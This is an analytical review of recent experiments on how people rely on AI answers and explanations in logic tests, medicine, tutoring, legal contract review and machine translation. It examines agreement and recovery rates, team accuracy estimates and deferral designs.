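The best result for written explanations comes from *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in Human-AI Collaboration* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), whose figures illustrated the formula for team accuracy earlier. Eighty university students with backgrounds in science and engineering each answered ten logic questions from the US law school admission test (LSAT) with help from ChatGPT-5. The researchers chose six questions that the model had answered correctly and four that it had got wrong, so its 60% accuracy on this set doesn't measure how good it is at such questions in general.

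| Shown with the model's answer | Agreement rate | Recovery rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| probability for each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

Only the students who read the model's explanations did better than the model. The formula shows where their advantage of 24 percentage points over the group with bare answers came from:

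0.6 × (0.892 − 0.625) + 0.4 × (0.475 − 0.275) = 0.16 + 0.08

Two thirds of the gain came from participants accepting more of the model's right answers, and one third came from their correcting more of its wrong ones. When the model was wrong, participants still gave a wrong answer most of the time.

Each group had only 20 students, who faced four wrong answers each, so each recovery rate is based on 80 responses. The group with explanations corrected 38 of them, and the group with only answers corrected 22. A few unusually able students could account for much of that difference. Cohen and colleagues also report the same test statistic for recovery as for accuracy, which looks like a copying error and leaves the significance of the recovery result unclear. No group answered the questions without the model, so we don't know whether the best group did better than students would have alone.

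Cohen and colleagues' experiment does not show that models explain logic better than experts do, because the model's explanations also differed from the experts' in content. They asked the model for a sentence or two about every answer option and showed students the unedited result. The experts' explanations were the one- or two-sentence arguments from Bansal and colleagues' experiment. Comments on every option let students compare the alternatives, much as Miller recommends, although these students also saw a recommendation.

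The probabilities were also a weak alternative. They were simply the model's stated confidence, which was often very high for wrong answers.

Explanations gave no measurable benefit on visual puzzles. A further 100 students each chose the missing panel in ten grids of shapes. Working alone, they got 24.6% right. The four groups that saw a model's answer got between 53.5% and 60.5%, with no significant differences between them. Students who read written explanations corrected 16.2% of the wrong answers, while those who saw probabilities corrected 37.5%. That gap fell just short of significance and may have other causes, since the two groups saw answers from different models and the researchers selected each group's puzzles separately.

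In a smaller study, Cohen and colleagues showed 27 students the model's answer and then an explanation. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when students saw the answer, and was 48.8% after they saw the explanation. Their confidence stayed flat when they saw the answer, but the explanation raised it from 3.61 to 3.81 on a five-point scale without improving accuracy.

The paper's main claim has changed since its first version. According to SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026), the original title was "The Persuasion Paradox", and the abstract claimed that fluent explanations systematically increase confidence and reliance. In August 2026 the researchers replaced the title, removed the word "persuasion" and reported that the difference in recovery on the visual puzzles was not significant. They now conclude that no single kind of support works best for every task. This fits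 the data better, since the LSAT results already conflicted with the idea that explanations generally fail.

### Whether the logic result counts against verification

Fok and Weld argue that explanations help only by letting people verify answers, and they had classified LSAT explanations as ones that don't allow this. In the older LSAT experiment, confidence scores alone had worked about as well as explanations. In Cohen and colleagues' experiment, however, students who saw only the model's answers or probabilities did worse than the model, while those who saw its explanations did better.

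The thesis could still hold if these explanations allowed some verification. An LSAT question contains a short argument and several options. If the explanation says that option B confuses a cause with a correlation, a student can reread option B to check. But a student with a visual puzzle must first translate a sentence such as "the inner shape rotates while the outer one changes colour" back into images. On the cost-benefit account, fewer people will bother. The partial recovery also fits this reading, because a perfect check would have caught every error.

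This interpretation is plausible, but it came after the results. If researchers can reclassify a task as verifiable whenever an explanation helps, the thesis predicts little. A fair test would measure how long people need to confirm or refute an answer with each kind of explanation, and how often they succeed, before anyone looks at team performance. Cohen and colleagues did not measure this, and their two tasks differed in too many other ways to settle the question. For now, the result counts against Fok and Weld's classification of LSAT explanations more than against their general claim.

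### Predictions with nothing to check

For some decisions, the reader cannot confirm the answer. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, asked 320 people to predict either whether a person earned more than a certain income or whether a pupil passed a course. Participants saw a table of facts, such as age, education or hours of study, and a prediction from GPT-4o. Some also saw an explanation in neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive language. The model was right 67% to 76% of the time, and the researchers kept the error rate in the experiment close to the model's own. After each of 20 decisions, participants learned whether they had been right.

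Explanations made no significant difference to accuracy. People followed the model more often when they had a neutral explanation than when they saw the prediction alone. In an exploratory analysis, much of this increase appeared to come from cases where the model was wrong. Extremely persuasive explanations slowed people down but did not make them follow the model more often than milder ones did, possibly because the exaggerated language put them off.

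Fok and Weld would expect this result, since nothing in the table can prove that a pupil passed. The result also shows that an unrealistic error rate isn't the only reason experiments find no benefit.

Explanations might work better if developers trained them to improve people's decisions. *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested this by asking people to tell AI-written text from human writing. People who saw only the text were right 50.2% of the time, no better than chance. Explanations trained on records of human decisions raised accuracy to 63.8%, while five other kinds of explanation raised it to between 51.2% and 55.2%.

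The best of the five weaker methods used the same training but replaced the human decisions with decisions by a language model. Given explanations written without any of this training, that simulated reader had been right 76.4% of the time, while people were close to chance. The researchers suspect that the simulated reader could already recognise AI writing. This is a reason for caution about tests like Mayne and colleagues', in which language models stand in for human readers, because an explanation that helps a model may not help a person.

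### Models that are wrong unusually often

The AI answers in most of these experiments were wrong far more often than those of current models on many tasks. The error rate was 50% for Warren and colleagues and for Kim and colleagues, 40% for Cohen and colleagues and 30% for Irons and colleagues. High error rates let researchers measure recovery with far fewer people. If each participant answers ten questions with a model that is right 95% of the time, about 60% of participants will never see a wrong answer. But as Kim and colleagues acknowledge, 50% accuracy is significantly worse than the state of the art.

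The model's error rate can determine which kind of help looks best. The last column below uses the formula for team accuracy to estimate the team's accuracy if the model were right 95% of the time and people's agreement and recovery rates stayed the same. For Irons and colleagues, rejecting a wrong answer counts as recovery.

| Experiment and help | Accuracy in the experiment | Estimate with a model right 95% of the time |
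|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues: answer only | 44.5% | 64.9% |
| Kim and colleagues: explanation | 47.7% | 75.2% |
| Kim and colleagues: links | 52.6% | 71.3% |
| Kim and colleagues: both | 51.5% | 77.1% |
| Irons and colleagues: full article | 85.7% | 90.0% |
| Irons and colleagues: passages | 83.1% | 84.0% |
| Irons and colleagues: explanation | 80.8% | 95.2% |
| Cohen and colleagues (LSAT): answer only | 48.5% | 60.8% |
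| Cohen and colleagues (LSAT): explanation | 72.5% | 87.1% |

Links alone gave the highest accuracy in Kim and colleagues' experiment, but explanations alone would do better if the model were right more than about 75% of the time, because people would then mostly need to accept right answers. With a model that was right 95% of the time, the ranking in Irons and colleagues' experiment would also change, and the explanations that hid most of the errors would give the highest accuracy. Only the group given those explanations would do better than people who accepted every answer, and only by 0.2 percentage points. Cohen and colleagues' best group would be more accurate than the model only if the model were right less than about 81% of the time.

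Average accuracy is a poor guide when some mistakes do more harm than others. Suppose people check 1,000 answers, 50 of them wrong. At Irons and colleagues' rates, people with the full article would miss 13 errors and wrongly reject 87 right answers. People with explanations would miss 30 errors and wrongly reject 18 right answers. The full article is the better choice if missing an error is more than about four times as harmful as rejecting a right answer. It could easily be that harmful if a missed error costs someone their income, while a rejection only means that a caseworker rechecks the file.

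These estimates also assume that people behave the same way when errors are rare, which is doubtful. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) reports that people who label data miss a larger share of targets when targets are rarer. In one experiment, they missed more than half when only 10% of items were targets. If the same applies to a model's errors, recovery rates will fall as models improve. The remaining errors may also be harder to spot. But people would probably agree with right answers more often as they learned to trust the model, so overall accuracy could rise or fall.

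Average results are more encouraging with stronger models. In *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models* (2026), people answered questions before and after reading a model's analysis. GPT-5.1's analysis helped in 25.6% of cases and did harm in 2.4%. Across all the models tested, accuracy rose from 45.7% to 57.5%.

High error rates are realistic under deferral, a common arrangement in which the model handles the cases it is confident about and people receive the rest, where it is most likely to be wrong. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) looked at 122 such low-confidence questions, 76 of which the model had answered incorrectly. Showing people the model's top two answers made them more accurate when the model was right but did not meaningfully help when it was wrong, and more often than not they adopted a wrong answer. The experiments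 with 50% or 60% accuracy may therefore better represent the cases a system passes to a person than its work as a whole.

Errors in experiments can also differ from those models make in ordinary use. Kim and colleagues obtained wrong explanations by asking a model why a false answer was correct, and Irons and colleagues asked for plausible mistakes. Warren and colleagues and Cohen and colleagues used errors that their models had made unprompted. We don't know whether requested mistakes are easier or harder to catch, but an explanation written to defend an assigned answer may lack the hesitation that might accompany a real error.

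*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) tested advice that was almost always wrong. In five experiments, 3,132 people answered questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could always decline to answer. They declined 17% to 44% of the questions without AI, depending on the experiment, and 1% to 8% with AI advice. In one experiment without payment for accuracy, AI advice lowered the share of right answers from 28% to 10% and raised average confidence from 29.6 to 75.9. Rewards for right answers and penalties for wrong ones made people somewhat more careful, but most still answered nearly every question.

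Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this can't be sensible delegation, because the advice was usually wrong. But participants couldn't have known this, and some leading models answered most of the questions correctly when the researchers tested them. People who are used to a reliable assistant can reasonably expect it to stay reliable. The experiment still shows what can happen when such an assistant fails without warning. Warren and colleagues' participants, who had documents to read and an explicit option to do more research, declined to use the model's verdict in 45% of cases.

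### Asking a chatbot about symptoms

In most of these experiments, researchers chose the question and prepared the model's response in advance, whereas real users have to describe the problem themselves. Bean and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a randomised trial published in *Nature Medicine*. They gave 1,298 people in Britain written medical scenarios and asked what condition might be responsible and what to do, from caring for themselves at home to calling an ambulance. Participants either used one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or looked for help wherever they normally would.

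When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in less than 44.2%. They did no better than the people who found their own help.

Conversation transcripts showed that some participants left out symptoms that the model needed. In other conversations, the model mentioned a relevant condition, but the participant didn't include it in the final answer. The models are now old, and newer ones may ask better questions. But when the models had the full facts, they already named the condition correctly almost every time, so greater medical knowledge could have improved that result very little.

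The formula for team accuracy doesn't capture this kind of failure because it treats the model's answer as fixed before the person sees it. In a conversation, the answer depends on what the person has said. Someone who doesn't mention that a headache came on suddenly may receive a sensible explanation of why it is probably a tension headache. A reliable medical website would confirm that explanation, since it is correct for the symptoms described. To catch the error, the patient would have to know that the sudden onset mattered.

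## Experiments with trained professionals

Professionals' knowledge of their field can help them notice wrong answers and bad explanations more often than lay users do. A doctor, for example, would know that a sudden headache can be dangerous and would ask about it. Experiments in medicine, law and teaching suggest that this knowledge helps only people who can judge the case well without the model, and many of the trained professionals in these experiments could not.

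### Doctors, tutors and lay people

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports the most direct comparison, with 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians. The skin disease diagnoses came from models that classify photographs, not text, but some participants also read an explanation written by a language model. Others saw only the diagnosis and a confidence score, or were shown either a heat map of the image regions that had influenced the diagnosis or similar pictures with the same diagnosis.

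Each layperson judged whether 12 moles were harmless or melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. The model was right about 10 of the 12. Its help raised average accuracy from 69.7% to 75.8%, but the gain depended entirely on the model being right.

| Shown to lay people | Change in accuracy when the model was right | Change when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| diagnosis and confidence | +8.6 points | −14.6 points |
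| heat map | +9.5 points | −15.3 points |
| similar pictures | +10.9 points | −17.0 points |
| written explanation | +13.4 points | −21.1 points |

Compared with the diagnosis and confidence score, the written explanation added 4.8 points when the model was right and subtracted 6.5 when it was wrong. On these figures, it is the better choice if the model is right more than about 58% of the time. It therefore gave lay people the largest average gain, 7.7 points, even though it did the most harm when the model was wrong.

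The physicians had the harder task of typing up to three possible diagnoses for each photograph, and without help only 11.5% of their first choices were correct. The model, which was right in about 79% of their cases, raised this by 21.5 percentage points, and its wrong answers barely affected their accuracy. The reason Xu offers in *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia's biomedical informatics department, is that experts can test an explanation against what they already know, whereas less experienced users may treat it as part of the evidence.

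The results can also be interpreted less flatteringly. A wrong model can do little to lower the accuracy of a physician who is right 11.5% of the time, because she would probably have been wrong anyway. Lay people chose between two options and started near 70%, so their accuracy could fall much further.

To separate expertise from the difficulty of the task, Xu and colleagues gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students. The students relied on the model more, whether it was right or wrong. More of them also counted as "deferential", meaning that they never gave a correct answer when the model was wrong. That measure is doubtful, because each participant met only about 2.5 wrong answers. Suppose a physician ignores the model completely and is right 11.5% of the time. Her chance of counting as deferential is still about 74%:

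(1 − 0.115)^2.5 ≈ 0.74

A student who knew less would have an even higher chance, so the measure partly records lack of knowledge.

Written explanations helped the physicians least, raising accuracy by 17.7 points, compared with 25.8 for the diagnosis and confidence score. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that clinicians did best with no explanation, but this difference was not statistically significant. With written explanations, however, physicians' confidence matched their accuracy more closely (a correlation of 0.49, compared with 0.08 without the model). This is useful because physicians who know when they are unsure can refer the patient to a dermatologist.

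When physicians saw the model's answer and written explanation before making their own diagnosis, the share classified as deferential was 19 percentage points higher than when they diagnosed first. Final accuracy did not differ significantly between the two orders.

In teaching, *AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) avoided the problem of unequal tasks by giving 47 trained tutors and 48 crowdworkers the same work. Participants judged whether a tutor's praise was effective. Under the guidelines, effective praise had to, for example, credit the student's effort and not their talent. Each participant worked under all five conditions. In each condition, GPT-4 suggested a verdict on 20 items and was right on 16.

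| Shown with the praise | Tutors: right when the model was right | Tutors: right when it was wrong | Tutors: accuracy | Crowdworkers: right when the model was right | Crowdworkers: right when it was wrong | Crowdworkers: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 74.9% | 48.4% | 69.6% | 77.7% | 46.4% | 71.4% |
| verdict | 79.4% | 34.0% | 70.3% | 86.6% | 24.5% | 74.2% |
| verdict and written reasons | 84.4% | 25.0% | 72.6% | 88.5% | 20.3% | 74.8% |
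| verdict and highlights | 79.8% | 34.6% | 70.7% | 90.1% | 20.8% | 76.2% |
| all three | 84.0% | 28.2% | 72.9% | 91.7% | 16.1% | 76.8% |

Tutors rejected more of the model's wrong verdicts than crowdworkers did, but they also rejected more of its right ones. When participants saw only the verdict, the formula for team accuracy gives the net effect of the tutors' scepticism:

0.2 × 9.5 − 0.8 × 7.2 = −3.9 percentage points

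With these rates, the tutors would have done better than the crowdworkers only if the model had been right less than about 57% of the time.

Written reasons made both groups accept more verdicts, both right and wrong, while highlights did not significantly change how often they accepted either. Neither kind of explanation significantly improved accuracy, and both slowed people down. Written reasons added about five seconds to a judgement that otherwise took six or seven seconds.

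The result is weak evidence about how experienced experts would perform. The tutors were 22 years old on average and no more accurate than the crowdworkers when both worked alone. Everyone had also just studied the guidelines for effective praise. The tutors seem to have been as sceptical of the model as professionals would be, but without the greater accuracy that professionals would have. Their scepticism left them worse off because the model was right 80% of the time.

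### Reasons, ranked lists and citations

Radiologists know far more about scans than crowdworkers do, so they could plausibly follow a model's reasoning closely enough to find its mistakes. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 101 US radiologists. Each diagnosed 20 cases from a quiz in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, and each case consisted of a few lines of text and one or two scans. The advice came from a February 2024 version of GPT-4.

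A control group of 24 received no advice. Another 24 saw a short answer with little or no explanation, and 30 saw five possible diagnoses in order of likelihood, each with a short justification. The table counts only the first of these five. The remaining 23 saw a chain of thought leading to one diagnosis. The ranges arise because radiologists behaved differently depending on whether the explanation was itself correct.

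| Advice | Model right | Radiologists followed it when right | Radiologists followed it when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| short answer | 75% | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| ranked list | 65% | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| chain of thought | 80% | 91–94% | 30% |

Physicians who saw the model's chain of thought were the most accurate, beating the control group by 12.2 percentage points, the group with the list by 9.7 and the group with the short answer by 7.2. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing the reasoning helps physicians find and correct the model's errors.

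Their figures support this only when the chain of thought is compared with the list. Radiologists who read a chain of thought followed wrong advice about as often as those who saw a short answer. They also received better advice, because GPT-4 was right in one more case out of 20 when asked to reason step by step. Those five points could account for much of the 7.2-point advantage. The chain of thought still had an advantage in a regression that controlled for the model's correctness. But it had no significant advantage when the researchers kept only cases where the model was right in all formats or wrong in all formats. Accuracy in those cases was 94.0% with the chain of thought, 95.8% with the list and 89.6% with the short answer. That comparison excludes the cases where the format changed the model's answer, and perhaps also those where advice mattered most.

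The list's poor result is more surprising, because doctors routinely work with lists of possible diagnoses. The model put the correct diagnosis first in 13 cases and second in another three. When the first entry was wrong, a radiologist who distrusted it had a good chance of finding the right answer in second place, but most gave the first diagnosis anyway. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five options may look complete and discourage people from thinking of others. The groups also faced different errors, seven with the list and four with the chain of thought, so some of the list's errors may have been harder to catch.

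This does not quite test Miller's proposal, because a list ranked by likelihood still contains a recommendation. The tool he imagined would set out the evidence for and against each diagnosis without recommending one.

In all these groups, radiologists did worse than the model alone. Specialists may gain more from explanations in terms they already use. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* reports a test of another image classifier with 76 dermatologists. Adding explanations to the model's answers raised their average accuracy from 79.9% to 82.7%, though 20 dermatologists got worse while 34 improved.

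Citations ought to help professionals more than reasons do, since a trained reader can check whether a passage supports a claim. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), Chanda, Wies and colleagues built CORA, a system that searches dermatology guidelines and a textbook, then answers using the passages it finds. Forty-six physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone. After each answer, they saw CORA's answer with its cited passages, judged whether each passage supported that answer, and could change their own.

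Physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. When a physician and CORA disagreed and one of them was right, the physician's judgement of the citations was strongly associated with what the physician did.

| What the physician did | At least one citation seemed to support CORA | No citation seemed to support CORA |
|---|---|---|
| was wrong at first and switched to CORA's right answer | 93 of 121 | 17 of 50 |
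| was right at first and resisted CORA's wrong answer | 8 of 23 | 23 of 25 |

Chanda and colleagues call the lower left figure a safety risk because physicians gave up a correct answer in 15 of 23 cases where a citation seemed to support a wrong one. A cited passage can look like what Fok and Weld call a certificate, because it concerns the right disease and drug, without proving that the answer is correct.

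Yet following a well-supported answer was usually sensible. In the table's left column, CORA was right in 121 disagreements and the physician in 23. Even where no citation seemed supportive, CORA was right 50 times and the physician 25. By refusing these unsupported answers, physicians kept 23 right answers of their own but missed 33 of CORA's. Across all 219 disagreements, physicians gave 141 right final answers. They would have given 171 if they had always adopted CORA's answer. Those who accepted a wrong answer because a citation seemed relevant made a serious mistake, but their choice was not necessarily unreasonable given what they could see.

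The experiment also cannot establish that the citations caused physicians to switch, because no group saw CORA's answer without them. Physicians rated the passages after seeing the answer, so those who already found it convincing may have rated its citations generously. Only 48 decisions involved a physician who was right and a CORA answer that was wrong. The questions came from the roughly 45% for which CORA classified the evidence it found as sufficient, and the researchers removed the names of the guidelines and the textbook, which a physician would normally take into account.

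### Wrong labels without explanations

News reports in 2026 described 223 physicians who kept trusting wrong AI classifications. That total combines two experiments in *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026), which had 105 and 118 participants. Neither tested explanations. The physicians saw only a label, without a reason for it, a confidence score or information about the system's accuracy.

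Physicians decided whether to give an invented drug to each of 60 imaginary patients with an invented disease. An "AI" labelled half the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as having low sensitivity, though the labels meant nothing. After each decision, the physician learned whether the patient had recovered.

In the first experiment, 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients recovered, whatever their label. The drug's true effectiveness was therefore 50 on the physicians' rating scale. Physicians treated 89% of the patients labelled highly sensitive and 56% of the others. They rated the drug's effectiveness at 69.5 for the first group and 51.0 for the second.

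The physicians' own choices made the labels look right. At those treatment rates, we would expect recovery in about 65% of patients labelled highly sensitive and 48% of the others:

0.893 × 0.70 + 0.107 × 0.20 ≈ 0.65

0.557 × 0.70 + 0.443 × 0.20 ≈ 0.48

A physician who looked only at how often each group recovered would conclude that the AI had classified the patients well. To discover the error, she would have to compare treated and untreated patients within each group, but she had left few highly sensitive patients untreated.

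In the second experiment, 70% of patients recovered whether or not they took the drug, so the drug had no effect. Physicians still rated its effectiveness at 67.6 for patients labelled highly sensitive and 47.2 for the others.

Vinas and colleagues had earlier found a similar result with members of the public, which suggests that medical training gave the physicians little protection. But their training could not have taught them about an invented disease, just as it cannot help a clinician check a translation from a language she does not read. Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that following the label could be a reasonable response to such uncertainty, since doctors usually work with classifications that others have validated. That defence is weaker for the physicians' ratings of the drug, which they could have based on the recoveries they saw.

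Teaching professionals about AI may not be enough either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial in Pakistan with physicians who had completed 20 hours of AI training that covered how to evaluate a model's output critically. Half of them received advice from ChatGPT-4o with deliberate errors in three of six cases. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on clinicians and AI, reports that wrong advice still misled physicians with such training.

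### Legal staff checking contracts

For legal text, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues designed an experiment that other researchers could use as a model. They recruited people with degrees in administration and law who worked in legal roles. Participants read statements about non-disclosure agreements, which are contracts that oblige someone to keep information secret, and decided whether the contract supported each statement, contradicted it or didn't mention it. An invented example is the statement that the recipient may share the information with its employees.

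Several features of the design made participants think before they relied on the model:

- They first had up to three minutes to answer a question about the contract, which checked that they had paid attention.
- They then had seven minutes for the statement and could not move on before 90 seconds had passed.
- In the versions without explanations, they saw the model's answer only if they pressed a button, which appeared after a delay.
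- In the versions with explanations, they made a decision before seeing the explanation and could then revise it.

The researchers compared five presentations and collected 1,108 judgements. All but the simplest gave participants a role to play, a "don't know" option and an invented work record in which a superior asked them to use that option less. In three presentations, participants also learned the correct answer after each decision.

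Performance is given as an F1 score, which balances two measures. Precision is the share of cases given a label that deserve it, and recall is the share of cases deserving the label that receive it:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

| Presentation | F1 points below the model alone | Right when the model was right | Right when the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| answer and confidence | 17.0 | 76.0% | 28.1% |
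| the same, with role, record and "don't know" | 18.5 | 77.3% | 14.3% |
| the same, with feedback | 10.7 | 84.2% | 26.9% |
| with feedback and highlights | 9.6 | 87.0% | 14.8% |
| with feedback and similar training examples | 10.0 | 86.3% | 15.4% |

The examples in the last row were the three that most influenced the model's answer. In every version, participants scored at least 9.5 F1 points below the model alone, and they were right in at most 28% of the cases the model got wrong. Feedback significantly raised the agreement rate. Adding highlights to feedback was associated with slightly more agreement and much less recovery. If the model is right 88.7% of the time, as it was on the full test set, the extra agreement adds about 2.5 percentage points of accuracy and the lost recovery removes about 1.4.

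When participants could choose whether to see the model's answer, they looked at it for only a little over half of the statements, so they sometimes failed to follow a correct answer because they had never seen it. The main experiment had no group working without the model, so we cannot tell from it whether the model helped. In a small preliminary check without the model, all five participants correctly judged a statement about a short contract, and four of five correctly judged one about a long contract.

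The model, Flan-T5-3B, dates from 2022 and is very small by current standards. Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues trained it for this task but not to write reasons, so no version included a prose explanation. A current model would probably make fewer errors and could quote the clause behind its answer. The figures are therefore a poor guide to today's legal tools, but the study's design would work well for testing them.

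### Sending only the doubtful cases to people

Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues concluded that having professionals check all of the model's answers was part of the problem. Professionals will miss the model's errors unless they study the contract closely, and by then they have done most of the work themselves. The researchers therefore examined deferral, in which a second model picks out the answers that are probably wrong and a human reviews them.

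The contract model mislabelled 237 of 2,091 test statements, or 11.3%. At 212 seconds per statement, legal staff would need about 14 hours to review the mislabelled statements and about 123 hours to review all 2,091.

To estimate how well staff would do, the researchers gave 43 people a total of 73 statements that the model had got wrong and warned them that its answers were probably mistaken. The participants' F1 score was 34.2%. The researchers then calculated what a perfect deferral system would achieve:

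0.887 × 100% + 0.113 × 34.2% = 92.6%

This figure is neither an accuracy nor an F1 score. 0.887 and 0.113 are shares of the statements, so multiplying each by the accuracy on its group and adding the results would give the overall accuracy. F1 scores for separate groups do not combine this way, because precision and recall depend on how mistakes are distributed across all the labels.

The 92.6% figure is a rough estimate, and it reflects the model more than the staff. It is 13.9 points higher than the best team's result in the main experiment. About ten of those points come from leaving the model's correct answers unchanged, and only 3.9 come from the cases that people decide.

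Deferral was also far from perfect. The best deferral model, a version of GPT-3.5 trained for the purpose, identified 30% of the errors, so about 166 of the 237 wrong answers would go through without review. Giving deferral models the highlights made them slightly worse at finding errors. These models are old too, and newer ones may do better.

The labels treated as correct were also unreliable. Some participants disputed them, so one of the researchers checked 29 of the deferred statements and changed the label for 11. On those 29, the participants' F1 score rose from 34.9% to 79.4%, and the model's from zero to 27.3%. The researcher changed a label only after reaching the same view as the participant, so the corrections favoured the participants by design. Still, if that many apparent errors are open to dispute, the recovery rates in the main experiment probably understate how often legal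 staff were right. Deferral makes this problem worse because it concentrates disputed cases in the set that people review.

Explanations in such a system could instead help reviewers find relevant text. Participants said the highlights often led them to the relevant part of the contract even when the model's answer was wrong. Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues suggest telling reviewers this, so that they look at the highlighted clause and ignore the model's answer.

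Deferral also changes who gets human attention. If Nevada used it for unemployment appeals, a referee could spend an hour on each doubtful case, but most appeals would be decided without a referee reading them. If the second model missed an error in a claimant's case, no professional would be there to catch it.

### Outside a single session

None of these professionals made decisions about real patients or clients. Spitzer and colleagues paid no bonus for accuracy and counted every wrong diagnosis equally, whether it would have delayed cancer treatment or made no difference. The physicians in the skin experiment could not ask a patient's age or how long a rash had been there. Professionals might check more carefully when someone's health or their own licence is at risk, and they would usually have more information to check against.

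Professionals often have less time at work than the radiologists had in the experiment, which set no time limit. A physician with a full waiting room may not read the chains of thought, which averaged 189 words. Chen and colleagues similarly worry that teachers working late at night might accept a verdict without reading the reasons. On Vasconcelos and colleagues' cost-benefit account, time pressure should make people less willing to check a verdict, especially when the explanation takes long to read.

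Professionals also rarely decide alone. Chanda et al. told physicians not to consult colleagues or textbooks, but many would normally do so to settle a disagreement with CORA. A second opinion from a colleague could raise the recovery rate considerably, provided the colleague has not consulted the same model.

The sessions were also short. Legal staff judged at most six statements each, and tutors judged only 100 pieces of praise. Over months, users could learn which kinds of case a model gets wrong, or stop looking for errors because they so rarely find one. Their own skills might change too. Sánchez cites a study in which doctors began routinely using AI to detect precancerous growths in the bowel. In examinations they did without AI, the share in which they found such growths fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study was a single before-and-after comparison, so other changes could explain the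 drop, and it concerned images rather than text. If reading text works similarly, recovery rates measured in a first session will be too optimistic, because recovery depends on what the professional can still do without the model. Measuring this effect would require trials in working clinics and offices, with some cases decided without AI.

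## Machine translation, where the user cannot read the text

Professional knowledge does little to help someone who cannot read the model's output. A doctor in an American emergency department who machine-translates discharge instructions into Chinese knows what the instructions should say, but not what the Chinese says. An asylum official reading a machine translation of an applicant's statement can read the output but not the source. Neither can compare the two texts. Highlighting words might show the doctor which English word led to a Chinese one, but not whether the Chinese word is right. Similarly, the official can't check the translation against quotations from the original statement, because she can't read them.

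US rules require a human to review machine translations of medical documents when accuracy is essential (Martos, Fields and colleagues, 2025, *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions*). But professional translation often takes days. *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence-based Translation Tools for Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* (Wu, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which only 8% of patients who preferred another language received their instructions in that language. Some doctors turn to free tools instead. Of the 65 physicians in *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation* (Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues, 2023), 17% used Google Translate monthly for discharge instructions and another 14% used it more often.

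### Scores, marks, back-translation and questions

A quality estimation model uses the source text and its translation to predict how a bilingual person would rate the translation. It gives each sentence a score, which developers can turn into a label such as "retains most of the meaning". The score doesn't identify the error, so a sentence with clumsy grammar can score about the same as one that states the wrong dose.

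Some of these models also mark words as errors and grade each error as minor, major or critical. The marks appear as coloured characters in the Chinese translation, which the doctor cannot read.

Back-translation means machine-translating the output back into the user's language so that she can compare it with what she wrote. According to *Translation in the Hands of Many* (2025), lay users often do this by hand because translation tools have no dedicated function for it. A doctor who cannot read the translation can still make this comparison, but the return translation can contain errors of its own.

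In an invented example, a doctor writes "Take one tablet once per day". The system should translate "once per day" as "una vez por día", but it leaves the English word "once" in the Spanish sentence, where it means eleven.

| | Error exposed | Error hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor's sentence | Take one tablet once per day | Take one tablet once per day |
| Spanish for the patient | Tome una tableta once por día | Tome una tableta once por día |
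| Back-translation | Take one tablet eleven per day | Take one tablet once per day |

In the right-hand column, the return system has made a second error. It may have copied the word unchanged, or replaced eleven tablets with a more plausible meaning. The doctor sees her own sentence again and hands over the sheet. *INVAR-Agri* (2026) cites a real case from early research, in which the idiom "tit for tat" came back perfectly from a bad translation. The return step can also garble a good translation and raise a false alarm.

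Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025), in *AskQE*, add questions to back-translation. Their method has four steps:

1. A language model lists simple facts stated in the source sentence, and another model removes any that the sentence doesn't support.
2. A language model uses the sentence and the remaining facts to write questions.
3. The same model answers each question twice, once from the source and once from the back-translation.
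4. Software compares each pair of answers.

The user can see the answers side by side or a single score, which is the average similarity D over N questions:

score = Σ D(answer from source, answer from back-translation) ÷ N

For the tablet sentence, the questions might be what to take and how often. Both answers to the first are "one tablet", a similarity of 1. The answers to the second are "once per day" and "eleven per day", which share two of three words:

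score = (1 + 0.67) ÷ 2 ≈ 0.83

In tests with planted errors, translations with only spelling mistakes averaged 0.815 on this measure, compared with 0.496 for translations with altered meanings. The elevenfold overdose would therefore score like a spelling mistake. A doctor who saw the two answers side by side would be much more likely to notice the overdose. But if the back-translation hides the error, both answers are "once per day" and comparing them does not reveal it. Ki and colleagues hypothesize that a good back-translation system will hide few errors and mostly cause false alarms.

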